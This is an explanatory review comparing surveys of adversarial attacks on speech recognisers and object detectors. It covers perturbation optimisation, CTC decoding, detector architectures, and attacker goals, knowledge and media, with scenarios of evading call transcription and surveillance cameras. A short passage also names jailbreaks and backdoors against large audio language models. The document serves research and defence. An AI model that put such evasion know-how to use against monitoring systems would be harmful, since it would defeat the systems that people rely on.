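# Adversarial attacks on speech recognition and object recognition: what the surveys cover and where they differ

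## How speech recognisers and object detectors work, and what an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, usually with changes that a person barely notices or doesn't notice at all. The alteration is called the perturbation and written δ, so if the original picture or recording is x, the model receives x + δ. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, which take a picture of fixed size and return one label for the whole picture. Speech recognisers and object detectors are also vulnerable. A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text, and voice assistants and transcription services depend on it. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each box. Self-driving cars and surveillance cameras need this ability. Both kinds of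 model return something more complicated than a single label and take more steps to produce it, and researchers have written separate surveys of the attacks on each.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, labelled correctly, and computed a small perturbation for each that made the network label it "ostrich". They magnified the perturbations tenfold to make them visible in print. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, about half were still classified correctly, but a computed perturbation with roughly a sixteenth of that spread reduced accuracy to zero. Between 2% and 87% of the digits altered using one network also caused errors in another, depending on the pair, an effect now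 known as transfer.

### The attack as an optimisation

Write f for the model and t for the output the attacker wants. Ideally the attacker would find the smallest δ for which f(x + δ) = t, with every pixel still inside the range that a picture allows. That problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with an easier one:

minimise over δ: loss(f(x + δ), t) + c · ‖δ‖

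The loss is the same kind of number that engineers minimise when they train a model. It is small when the output is close to t and large when it is far away. The second term, ‖δ‖, is the size of the perturbation, which can be measured in several ways, and the constant c sets how heavily size is penalised. If c is too high, the optimiser barely changes the picture and the label stays the same, while a c that is too low changes the label but leaves visible damage. The attacker therefore tries a range of values and keeps the one that gives the successful example closest to the original, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains. The formula also applies to sound, and *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, uses it with a recording as x and a text as t.

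To solve it, the attacker reuses the machinery of training. Training computes how the loss responds to each weight in the network and adjusts the weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss responds to each pixel or audio sample. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted as their main tool. It replaces the price c with a fixed budget ε, the furthest that any single value may move from the original. One step, for an attacker who only wants the correct output y to disappear, is

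new x = Π( current x + α · sign(gradient of the loss for y) )

where α is the step length and Π, the projection, pulls back any value that has left the budget. Take three pixels with original values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, a budget of 0.03 and a step of 0.01. Suppose a random start and some earlier steps have brought them to 0.525, 0.19 and 0.80, and the gradient is positive, negative and positive. The step moves them to 0.535, 0.18 and 0.81. The pixel at 0.535 has now strayed too far, so the projection returns it to 0.53, and the other two keep their new values. An attacker who wants a particular output t uses the loss for t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. A single step as long as the whole budget is the older fast gradient sign method.

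Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. However, the images were small, either digits or 32-pixel photographs. Abdullah and colleagues argue that speech is harder to optimise because, when a recogniser carries information from one time step to the next, the attacker must account for all the time steps at once.

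### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

All of this requires gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights, the architecture and the training procedure has white-box access. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box access lies between the two, and the surveys describe it differently. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who knows the architecture of a defence but not its parameters. In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a grey-box attacker knows one or more modules of the speech system but not all of them. Without the real weights, an attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that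 it transfers to the target.

A targeted attack must produce a specific output the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack needs only a wrong one. In speech recognition, the target is a whole sentence, and an untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript has even one wrong word. In object detection, the target is usually a class label for one object, but Nguyen and colleagues also count an attack that makes an object vanish as targeted, with "background" as the target.

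### From microphone to text

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals, typically 16,000 times a second for speech (8,000 on telephone lines). At the higher rate, a five-second command is a list of 80,000 numbers, and an attacker with access to the file can change every one. The system then filters out some noise, finds the stretches that contain a voice and cuts them into short overlapping frames. Abdullah and colleagues give 20 milliseconds as the usual frame length, which is 320 samples at the higher rate.

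Within so short a frame the sound hardly changes, so it makes sense to ask which frequencies it contains. The discrete Fourier transform answers this. In the form given in the lecture notes *Speech Signal Analysis*, it is

X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−j2πkn/N), summed over the samples n of the frame

where N is the number of frequency bands and j is the square root of −1. The size of the complex number X(k) gives the strength of the k-th frequency band and its angle gives the phase, which the next steps discard. With N = 320 the bands lie 50 hertz apart.

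Human hearing separates low frequencies more finely than high ones, and recognisers imitate this with the mel scale:

mel(f) = 1127 · ln(1 + f/700)

Here f is a frequency in hertz. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hertz covers 521 mels, but going from 4,000 to 5,000 covers only 217. A bank of overlapping filters, spaced evenly in mels, adds up the energy in each region, and a logarithm compresses the result. Each frame becomes a list of perhaps 80 or 128 numbers. Older systems applied one more transform to remove correlations between these numbers. According to Chen and colleagues, most systems now skip it because neural networks work well enough with correlated inputs. (In the survey by Abdullah and colleagues, the mel formula has the strength of the sound where the frequency belongs, and the Fourier formula has the wrong angle.)

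A speech recogniser's hand-written feature extraction stage discards information, so quite different sounds can produce nearly the same features. An image classifier normally works on raw pixels, without such a stage.

The acoustic model, today a neural network, uses the features to compute probabilities for letters or speech sounds. Speech has many more frames than letters. According to figures collected in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a word in conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds, or 25 frames at one frame every 10 milliseconds, while an English word has about five letters. The training data also does not show which frame belongs to which letter.

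Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) deals with both problems by having the network choose one symbol for every frame, from an alphabet that includes a blank. A fixed rule then shortens the string, first merging runs of the same symbol and then deleting the blanks. With a hyphen for the blank, "ll-oo-ckk" becomes "l-o-ck" and then "lock". A blank between two identical letters keeps both, so "dinner" needs one between its two n's. For the same reason, "llo-ockk", which Abdullah and colleagues give as a string for "lock", would actually become "loock".

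Many frame-by-frame strings, or alignments, collapse to the same text, and the probability of the text is the sum of their probabilities. For example, in a recording of two frames with an alphabet of "a" and the blank, the network might give "a" a probability of 0.4 in frame 1 and 0.3 in frame 2.

| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | a |
| a | blank | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | a |
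| blank | a | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | a |
| blank | blank | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | (empty) |

The text "a" has a probability of 0.12 + 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.58. A program that took the most likely symbol in each frame would pick the blank twice and print nothing, although "a" is the more likely text. Real recordings have far too many alignments to list, so in training a dynamic-programming algorithm computes the sum efficiently. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum, here −ln 0.58 = 0.54. At recognition time, a beam search approximates the sum by following only the most promising candidates. The loss is defined for any text, spoken or not, so an attacker can put the CTC loss of a chosen sentence into the optimisation formula without deciding in advance when each letter should occur.

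CTC multiplies the frame probabilities together, which treats the symbols in different frames as independent given the recording. The network therefore learns little about which words go together, and designers add a separate language model to score how plausible each candidate transcript is.

Encoder-decoder models do without that assumption. Whisper, a recogniser whose weights OpenAI has released, is the best-known example. It takes 30 seconds of audio as 3,000 frames, shortens them to 1,500 vectors and passes these through an encoder. A decoder then writes the text token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

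p(text | recording) = p(token 1 | recording) · p(token 2 | token 1, recording) · …

Each token depends on the recording and on the tokens already written, so the decoder contains a language model, and one wrong token early on can change the rest of the transcript. Jurafsky and Martin rate such models as more accurate than CTC models, but CTC models can output letters while the person is still talking. This difference somewhat affects how far the older surveys apply, because Abdullah and colleagues describe decoding in CTC's terms and Whisper came after their survey.

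The usual score for a recogniser is the word error rate:

word error rate = 100 × (insertions + substitutions + deletions) / words in the correct text

Jurafsky and Martin give an example of a 13-word telephone utterance in which a recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, a word error rate of 76.9%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. In their table of results from 2023 and 2024, the rate for English ranges from 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks to 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Some other languages have higher rates, such as Swahili at 51.2%. The measure counts every word error equally, so a recogniser that turns "lock the door" into "unlock the door" has the same 33% error rate as one that writes "lock a door". This matters a good deal when someone causes the errors deliberately.

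### From image to boxes

An object detector returns a list of objects whose length depends on the picture. Nguyen and colleagues write each entry as five values: two coordinates for the position of the box, its height, its width and a class label. To produce these entries, the detector uses an objectness score to estimate whether a box contains any object and class scores to estimate which kind. Training typically minimises a weighted sum of three losses, for class, objectness and box position, and an attacker can target any of them.

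Faster R-CNN shows the steps most clearly. In the design of Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, a convolutional network first turns the image into a coarse grid of features, about 60 by 40 positions for a picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels. At each position the detector considers nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. That makes roughly 20,000 candidates. For every anchor a small network computes an objectness score and four corrections, a step called box regression. The two horizontal corrections are

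shift = (x − xₐ) / wₐ and stretch = ln(w / wₐ)

where x and w are the centre and width of the predicted box, and xₐ and wₐ those of the anchor. The vertical pair works the same way. For an anchor 128 pixels wide with its centre at 300, a shift of 0.25 and a stretch of 0.1 give a box about 141 pixels wide with its centre at 332. A perturbation that disturbs only these numbers leaves the label correct and puts the box in the wrong place.

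Dozens of candidate boxes overlap around any real object. Intersection over union measures the overlap between two boxes as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67. Non-maximum suppression uses this number to remove duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose overlap with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. Ren and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7, so both boxes in the example would be kept. If the offset were only 10 pixels, the overlap would be 0.82 and the lower-scoring box would be deleted. With the threshold at 0.7, about 2,000 proposals per image remain.

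To hide an object from such a system, an attacker has to lower the scores of the whole cluster of boxes around it. If a perturbation lowers only the score of the highest-scoring box, a neighbouring box that non-maximum suppression would have deleted takes its place.

Faster R-CNN passes the few hundred best proposals to a second network, which assigns each one to a class or to the background and adjusts its box again. This makes it a two-stage detector. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes training the two stages jointly, with class and box losses for both the anchors and the final detections.

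One-stage detectors skip the proposals. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and had a single network predict two boxes for each cell, 98 in all. For each box, the network is trained to predict a confidence equal to the probability of an object times the box's overlap with the true box. It also predicts one set of class probabilities for each cell. A box's final score for a class is its confidence times the cell's probability for that class, so a confidence of 0.6 and a probability of 0.9 for "dog" give 0.54. The system, known as YOLO, processed 45 images a second, while the most accurate version of Faster R-CNN processed about five on a different graphics card. Because YOLO predicts so few boxes, it also depends less on non-maximum suppression, which added only two to three points of accuracy.

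The third design removes both anchors and non-maximum suppression. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, short for detection transformer, which uses a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries. Each query yields either one labelled box or "no object". The review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023) gives the number of queries as 100 for COCO, a standard collection of photographs with an average of seven objects per image. During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one prediction, choosing the pairing with the best total score. A pair scores higher when the prediction gives the correct class a higher probability and when its box is closer to the true one. Every unpaired prediction should be "no object", so a second box on the same dog counts as a mistake, and the model learns not to produce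 duplicates. DETR matched a well-tuned Faster R-CNN overall, doing better on large objects and worse on small ones. Attacks that flood non-maximum suppression with boxes don't work on DETR, but its class scores and box coordinates are as exposed to attack as those of the earlier designs.

The usual accuracy score for all three designs is mean average precision, or mAP. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its overlap with a true box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. For each class, the detections are ranked from most to least confident. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision summarises the precision over all levels of recall. If the test images contain two cats and the ranked detections are right, wrong and right, precision is 1 when the detector finds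 the first cat and 2/3 when it finds the second. The simplest version of the calculation averages these two values to give an average precision of 0.83.

Papers calculate mAP differently. Ren and colleagues fix one threshold and average over the classes. Nguyen and colleagues use the name mAP only for a figure that is also averaged over several thresholds, as is the practice on COCO. This gives lower numbers for the same detector, so a fall in mAP in one paper may not be comparable with a fall in another. Averaging over classes can also hide an attack. On the 20 classes of the PASCAL VOC 2007 test, a Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 73.2% scored 86.4% on cats, 76.7% on people and 38.8% on potted plants. An attacker who made the detector miss every person but left the other 19 classes untouched would lower the mAP by less than four points.

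## The surveys, and how their attackers differ from those of image classification

Surveys of attacks on speech recognisers and vision models sort the attacks in different ways. Among the speech surveys, Abdullah and colleagues sort attacks by threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Chen and colleagues sort them by the part of the speech system they exploit. *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems* (Zhan, Tan and colleagues, 2022) divides them into white-box and black-box attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) focuses on hospitals, rescue services and the military.

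*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) reviews the vision research that followed the work of Szegedy and colleagues. Surveys of object detection came somewhat later, from Amirkhani, Karimi and Banitalebi-Dehkordi (*A survey on adversarial attacks and defenses for object detection*, 2022), Mi and colleagues (2023), and Nguyen and colleagues.

| Survey | Date | Scope | Ordered by | Leaves out |
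|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and colleagues | 2020 | Speech recognition and speaker identification (working out who is talking), attacks and defences | Threat model | Replayed recordings, words that sound alike, attacks on training data |
| Chen and colleagues | 2021 | Speech recognition, compared with image recognition at each step | Module of the speech system | Speaker verification, flaws in apps and operating systems, privacy leaks |
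| Zhan and colleagues | August 2022 | Attacks on speech recognition | White-box or black-box, then method | Defences |
| Huynh and colleagues | 2022 | Speech recognition in critical uses, attacks and defences | Attacker's knowledge and aim, then method | The medium through which the sound travels |
| Serban and colleagues | June 2020 | Image classification, attacks and defences | Attacker's goal, knowledge and strategy | Object detectors, attacks during training, most physical attacks |
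| Amirkhani and colleagues | September 2022 | Object detection and self-driving cars | Attacks, defences, then applications | Most applications other than driving |
| Mi and colleagues | 2023 | Object detection, attacks and defences | Attacks and defences | How to evaluate attacks, and which work best |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2024, in a journal in May 2025 | Attacks on object detection, with new tests | Eleven properties of the attacker and the attack | Most physical attacks |

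### What each survey really covers

Serban and colleagues use "object recognition" in their title to mean image classification, in which a model assigns one label to each image and should misclassify as few images as possible. This task does not involve the boxes that detectors predict. They mention speech recognition and semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel) only as other tasks in which people have found adversarial examples. Their survey is therefore little help with detectors, but it clearly describes the attacker that most research has assumed.

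Huynh and colleagues' survey also covers less than its title suggests. It compares nine attacks, all on research models such as DeepSpeech, which uses CTC, and Lingvo, an encoder-decoder, rather than on working systems in hospitals or command posts. Part of the reason, they note, is that nobody has released speech data from banking or the military. They also list an attack by Kreuk and colleagues as one on speech recognition and report that it raised the false positive rate from 16% to 46%. But a false positive rate applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a voice is the account holder's. Abdullah and colleagues, who wrote to the inventors of the attacks they listed, report that Kreuk's team did not expect this one to work on transcription.

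The two systematic speech surveys disagree about how to organize the field. Chen and colleagues object that organizing attacks by threat model doesn't show which parts of a speech system researchers have studied and which they have neglected. Their own table supports this. Of its 46 attacks, 24 exploit the acoustic model and 11 the microphone or other sensor hardware, while only three exploit the signal processing before the network and four the language model. But organizing attacks by module also loses information. A caller on a telephone line and a stranger with a loudspeaker may exploit the same module with very different access to it, and the table's only media are "digital" and "physical", neither of which fits a telephone line well.

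The surveys also differ in which attacks they include. Abdullah and colleagues exclude attacks that rely on words that sound alike, such as "flour" and "flower", because these exploit no specific part of the system. Chen and colleagues include them under the language model, and their examples are malicious add-ons for Amazon's Alexa whose names sound like those of trusted add-ons.

For detection, Nguyen and colleagues describe the survey by Amirkhani and colleagues as focused on self-driving cars. That is a little unfair, since according to its abstract it reviews detection in general, with driving as a further topic. Their own survey has a larger gap, because it sets physical attacks aside on the grounds that these are often digital attacks extended to cope with changes in lighting, pose and camera angle. Only three of the 23 attacks in its table have a physical version. Yet *PBCAT* (2025),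 a paper on defending detectors, reports that researchers have widely studied physical attacks on detectors, especially on the detection of people. Anyone who relied on the survey alone would get the wrong idea of what attackers of detectors usually try to do.

### Surveys of 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys often treat speech recognisers as part of a larger subject. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), on machines that act in the physical world, covers speech recognisers and speaker verifiers together in its part on hearing. It sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge and by whether they are digital or physical. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) is a practitioners' guide to several kinds of input, and the optimisation attacks on audio it describes date from 2018 and 2019. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) covers sound and vision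 together. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) covers systems that check who is speaking, which Chen and colleagues excluded.

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) shows a bigger change. These models can answer questions about sound and follow spoken instructions, as well as transcribe speech. The survey lists five kinds of attack on them: manipulation, jailbreaking (getting a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse), backdoors (hidden behaviour planted during training), privacy and bias. Manipulation is closest to what the older surveys cover. A jailbreak can succeed even if the model recognises every word correctly, so the word error rate doesn't measure whether a jailbreak worked.

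*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) covers both classification and detection. It lists the attacks each defence mitigates and the datasets used to show this. According to the survey, earlier surveys covered detection much less than classification.

### The classifier's attacker, and two people with something to hide

The attacker in Serban and colleagues wants either any wrong label or one specific wrong label. He has white-box or black-box knowledge, and in the black-box case he may have limited or unlimited queries and may see either the final label or the probability of every label. He has to keep the perturbation small, which is usually measured by the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, or the largest change to any one pixel. Serban and colleagues warn that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker,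 who may have little in common with real ones.

In an example from Abdullah and colleagues, a caller knows that a surveillance system records telephone calls and turns them into searchable text. She wants the system to get her words wrong while the person at the other end still understands them. An example for object recognition is a pedestrian who walks past a surveillance camera and wants the object detector behind it not to report him. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) names the detection of people as one of the most studied targets of physical attacks.

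Attackers of speech recognition and object recognition differ from attackers of image classifiers in both degree and kind. A difference of degree changes the amount of something that the image classifier's threat model already includes. A difference of kind involves something missing from that model.

### Output

An image classifier chooses one label from a fixed list of, say, 1,000, while a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 10,000 words can write 10²⁰ different five-word sentences. Chen and colleagues count the need to produce a whole phrase, such as "Echo, open the door", among the things that make attacks on speech harder. The larger number of possible answers is only a difference of degree, though. The attacker can put either a sentence or a label into the optimisation formula, and in both cases some wrong answers are easier to reach than others. For example, Abdullah and colleagues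 suggest that "lock" may be easier to turn into "clock" than into "open".

Unlike an image classifier's label, a transcribed sentence or a set of detected boxes can be partly wrong. To describe this, Abdullah and colleagues record two "granularities" for every attack: how much of the sound the attacker has to alter, and how much of the text changes as a result. Each can be a phoneme (a single speech sound), a word or a sentence. One attack might change a whole sentence of text by altering a single phoneme, while another might have to alter the whole spoken sentence to change one word. Only the first measure would be meaningful for an image classifier, which outputs a single label.

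The words or object labels in a false output also have to fit together. A speech recogniser's language model gives higher scores to words that go together, and some defences for object detectors check whether the objects in a scene normally occur together. Nguyen and colleagues describe attacks that evade this check by choosing false labels that suit the rest of the scene. One attack raises its success rate by also changing the labels of "helper" objects, which tend to appear near the victim object. Someone attacking an image classifier has only one label to change, so there are no others to keep consistent with it.

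Speech recognisers and image classifiers both take continuous input, so an attacker can shift each audio sample by a tiny amount, just as with a pixel. Both also produce discrete output, in the form of words or class labels. Abdullah and colleagues nevertheless contrast continuous images with language, which consists of separate tokens, and say that some speech models handle discrete data at both their inputs and their outputs. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* treats the continuous nature of audio as the main obstacle to defending such models. Speech recognition does differ in its decoding step, because a beam search has no gradient for the attacker to follow.

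An untargeted attack counts as a success if it causes a single wrong word, but that would not help the caller, because the rest of the transcript can still be right. Suppose she says a name five times, and the system gets it wrong 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it misses all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In the other two-thirds of such calls, a search for the name would find her call.

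The pedestrian likewise has to evade the detector in every frame. According to Nguyen and colleagues, monitoring people who pass through an area requires two to three frames a second. At two frames a second, a ten-second walk gives the detector 20 chances to spot him. If it misses him in 90% of frames, and the frames are independent, his chance of staying unseen throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real frames are not independent, and a shirt that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, so the true figure should be higher. Even so, an average success rate per image doesn't measure his chance of staying unseen for the whole walk.

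### Goals

| The attacker wants | Image classifier | Speech recogniser | Object detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific false answer | A chosen label | A chosen sentence | A chosen label on an object |
| Any error | Any other label | At least one wrong word | Any wrong box or label |
| Nothing reported | Only if "nothing" is one of the labels | An empty transcript, or a device that won't wake up | A vanished object |
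| Something reported that isn't there | Not a separate goal | A command that people hear as noise or music | An invented object |
| Delay | Not a usual goal | Not a usual goal | A flood of boxes that slows the system |

The surveys show that attackers of speech recognition and object detection have mostly had opposite goals. In the table of Abdullah and colleagues, 17 of 18 attacks are targeted, and nearly all of these aim to make a system recognize particular words. Of the 23 attacks that Nguyen and colleagues list, 11 aim to make objects vanish, six to cause wrong labels, and only three to make a system detect objects that aren't there. (Six more have no particular goal, one aims to cause delay, and two have several goals.) This is probably because the systems have different uses. A voice assistant acts on spoken commands, so an attacker gains by adding words to its input. Detectors are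 often used for monitoring, where an attacker gains by going unnoticed.

The counts depend slightly on how each survey classifies attacks. Abdullah and colleagues list Houdini, an attack from 2017, as targeted, while Chen and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues, and Huynh and colleagues list it as untargeted. In object detection, the meaning of "targeted" is unclear even within one survey. The table of Nguyen and colleagues lists one attack that makes the detector report objects that aren't there as non-targeted, but lists two others that can do this as targeted. It also lists as targeted an attack whose only purpose is to slow the detector down.

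In speech recognition, theVERY closest equivalent to hiding an object from a detector is making the recogniser output nothing. Chen and colleagues mention a sound that prevents people from waking their voice-controlled device. If a recogniser was trained with CTC, an attacker can target an empty transcript just like any other. An image classifier must always output one of its labels, so an attacker cannot have this goal unless the labels include one for "nothing". The goal therefore differs in kind from those of attacks on image classifiers, as does making a detector report a nonexistent object while it still reports the real ones correctly.

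Slowing the system down is an attack on its availability, whereas all the other goals concern the correctness of its output. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack that produces so many false boxes that non-maximum suppression takes too long. The surveys of speech recognition don't list slowing the system down among the attacker's goals, although a recogniser that generates text token by token does take longer to produce a longer transcript. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) includes a "denial-of-service" attack, but it only raises the word error rate, which Nguyen and colleagues would class as an attack on correctness.

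Speech researchers tend to dismiss untargeted attacks. Zhan and colleagues call Houdini not very threatening because it is untargeted, and *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022) treats untargeted errors as a lesser concern. This makes sense if the worry is that an attacker could make a voice assistant buy things, but it overlooks callers who only want to stop a system from transcribing what they say. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) is about protecting speakers' privacy from commercial speech recognisers, so the person who alters the sound is the one who needs protection.

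The pedestrian who wants to "vanish" can succeed even if the system still detects him. If it raises an alarm only for people, being labelled as something else is enough. Shrinking his box to a small part of his body might also work, if a later step discards small boxes. An attacker who wants a stop sign read as a speed limit needs the system to output that specific label.

### Knowledge, and the attacker who cannot ask

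Abdullah and colleagues divide what an attacker can know about a speech system into five components: the task (including the training data), the preprocessing, the feature extraction, the network and the decoding. A white-box attacker knows all five, while a black-box attacker knows only the task, for example that the system transcribes English. If the task is always known, the other four components can be known or unknown in 16 combinations, and the 14 that are neither white-box nor black-box are grey-box. Their example of a grey-box target is a Microsoft speaker recognition service for which the public can look up only the task and the feature extraction.

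Serban and colleagues say that grey-box attackers are uncommon in research on adversarial examples for classifiers. They appear more often in speech recognition and object detection because those systems have more parts to know about. In detection, for example, an attacker may know the architecture but not the training data. This is a difference of degree, since a classifier can also have preprocessing that the attacker doesn't know about.

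Abdullah and colleagues rank what they call the no-box attacker below the black-box attacker. The no-box attacker knows none of the five components. Their example is the caller, who knows only that the surveillance system will capture and transcribe her calls. She can't send it a test recording or see its transcripts. They describe this as the worst case for the attacker.

Under this definition, the no-box attacker doesn't know the task, but the caller knows that the task is transcription. Since "task" also covers the training data, the definition may mean that she doesn't know which languages or accents the system has learned. The only no-box attack in the survey's table, Kenansville, is listed with 15 queries, even though a no-box attacker has no way to query the target system. The title of the paper that introduced Kenansville calls it a black-box attack, and Zhan and colleagues also classify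 it as one.

These descriptions are compatible if "no-box" refers to the conditions under which someone uses an attack and "black-box" to the conditions under which she prepares it. The caller can practise on a commercial transcription service and see its transcripts, but then she has to hope that the surveillance system makes the same mistakes. Abdullah and colleagues and Chen and colleagues disagree about how likely that is for perturbations computed with gradients.

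Object detectors can face a no-box attacker too. The black-box attacker in Nguyen and colleagues may submit images and see the boxes and confidence scores that the detector returns. The pedestrian can do neither with the camera on the corner, so he has less access than any attacker they define. ZQA, an attack in their table, chooses in advance the objects and false labels most likely to work and doesn't keep querying the target. However, it alters the pixels of a digital image, which the pedestrian can't reach. The reference list of *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) includes AdvDDoS, which its inventors describe as a "zero-query" attack on commercial speech recognisers.

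An attacker of an image classifier could also be in this position, for instance if a website filters photographs and never explains its decisions. So the no-box attacker is at the far end of an existing scale and differs from other attackers only in degree. The difference is large in practice, because attacks that search by trial and error don't work against a system that returns no answers.

Black-box attackers also differ in how much of the system's output they see. A speech system might return "lock" alone, or "lock" with 90%, "look" with 7% and "lokk" with 3%. An attacker can use the percentages to tell whether a small change has brought the target closer. Voice assistants and transcription services often give only the text, and *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that recent research has moved towards attacks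 that need only the final transcription. Serban and colleagues draw the same distinction for classifiers, so the difference between speech and image attackers is again one of degree.

### Input

Chen and colleagues argue that attacks on speech take more computation because the input is larger. They compare one second of speech, at 8,000 samples, with the 784 pixels that LeNet, an early network for handwritten digits, takes as input. The comparison is lopsided because LeNet is tiny by current standards. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 600 pixels, the size used to describe Faster R-CNN earlier, contains 1.8 million numbers, about the same as 112 seconds of speech at 16,000 samples a second. A detector therefore usually has a larger input than a recogniser listening to a short command, and the input sizes of both differ from a classifier's only in degree.

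A recording also has an order in time, and this matters more than its size. A picture is complete before the attacker starts work. With live speech, the attacker would need to choose the perturbation for this moment before knowing the next word. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can solve a fresh optimisation problem quickly enough for streaming audio, which is why some researchers compute universal perturbations in advance that work on many inputs. Universal perturbations exist for classifiers as well, but there they are a convenience. For anyone who wants to disturb live speech, something of the kind is close to a necessity, and this comes from a difference of kind. (A detector that processes live video puts its attacker in a similar position, except that one printed pattern can serve for every frame.)

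This rules out many attacks for the caller. Abdullah and colleagues list 18 attacks but give preparation times for only five. Three took 4.6, 18 and 32 hours, and the other two, which both use signal processing, took seconds. In a normal conversation, even seconds are too long, so she needs a rule she can apply to her voice as she speaks. If she can send a recorded message instead, she can take as long as she wants to prepare it.

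Attacks on speech and images also differ in what the attacker can change. Sounds add up in the air, so a loudspeaker can add a perturbation to someone else's speech. Chen and colleagues note that the microphone always receives a mixture and that an attacker can broadcast a signal over a person's voice. Solid objects block one another, so a sticker on a road sign replaces what it covers and can't alter the image of anything else. A projector can add light to a scene but can't make anything darker. The formula x + δ therefore describes sound in a room almost literally, while for a printed patch it is mostly a notational convenience. This difference separates speech recognition from both image classification and object detection.

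Nguyen and colleagues record whether an attack changes the object, the background or the whole image, and whether it stays within a patch. The pedestrian can change only his own appearance. If he appears as a figure 100 pixels wide and 300 tall in a frame of 1,000 by 600, he covers 5% of it, and a patch of 50 by 50 pixels on his chest covers about 0.4%. He can make up for this by changing those pixels a lot. According to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), detectors are generally more robust than classifiers to tiny changes in pixels, and patches tend to catch the eye. He therefore has little reason to keep his changes to the pixels tiny, but he has to weigh fooling the detector against being noticed by people on the street.

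The caller controls everything she sends and can pass her whole voice through software before it enters the telephone network, but she is constrained by her listener. Abdullah and colleagues distinguish attacks that people can't hear, attacks that people hear as noise, and "clean" attacks, in which people hear ordinary speech or music and miss the hidden command. An attacker who wants a voice assistant to obey can use any of these, even noise, because nobody needs to understand the audio and there may be no original sentence to preserve. The caller can use only the clean type, and her friend must also be able to understand what she says. If she distorts her voice enough to defeat the system completely, her friend may not understand her either.

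For an attack on a classifier, Serban and colleagues require the altered image to stay close to the original. This requirement is roughly right for the caller but much too strict for someone who hides a command in noise. It is also too strict for the pedestrian, because his picture doesn't have to convey anything to anyone. He could wear a shirt that looks nothing like his old one, as long as it passes for a shirt.

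### Medium

Abdullah and colleagues distinguish four routes into a speech system. An attacker may submit the sound as an uncompressed file, play it through the air, send it over the telephone network, or use some other channel such as MP3 compression. They regard the file as the easiest route because nothing is lost. An attack that survives MP3 compression is stronger, and one that survives the telephone network or the air is stronger still. The telephone network adds static, codec compression, lost packets and irregular timing. Eight of the 18 attacks they survey have worked through the air, and only Kenansville has worked over a telephone line.

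Zhan and colleagues consider only two routes for an attack, in which the audio file is either fed directly to the recogniser or played to it over the air. Huynh and colleagues include no medium in their threat model. This is an odd omission for a survey of critical uses, where an attacker could rarely give the system a file directly.

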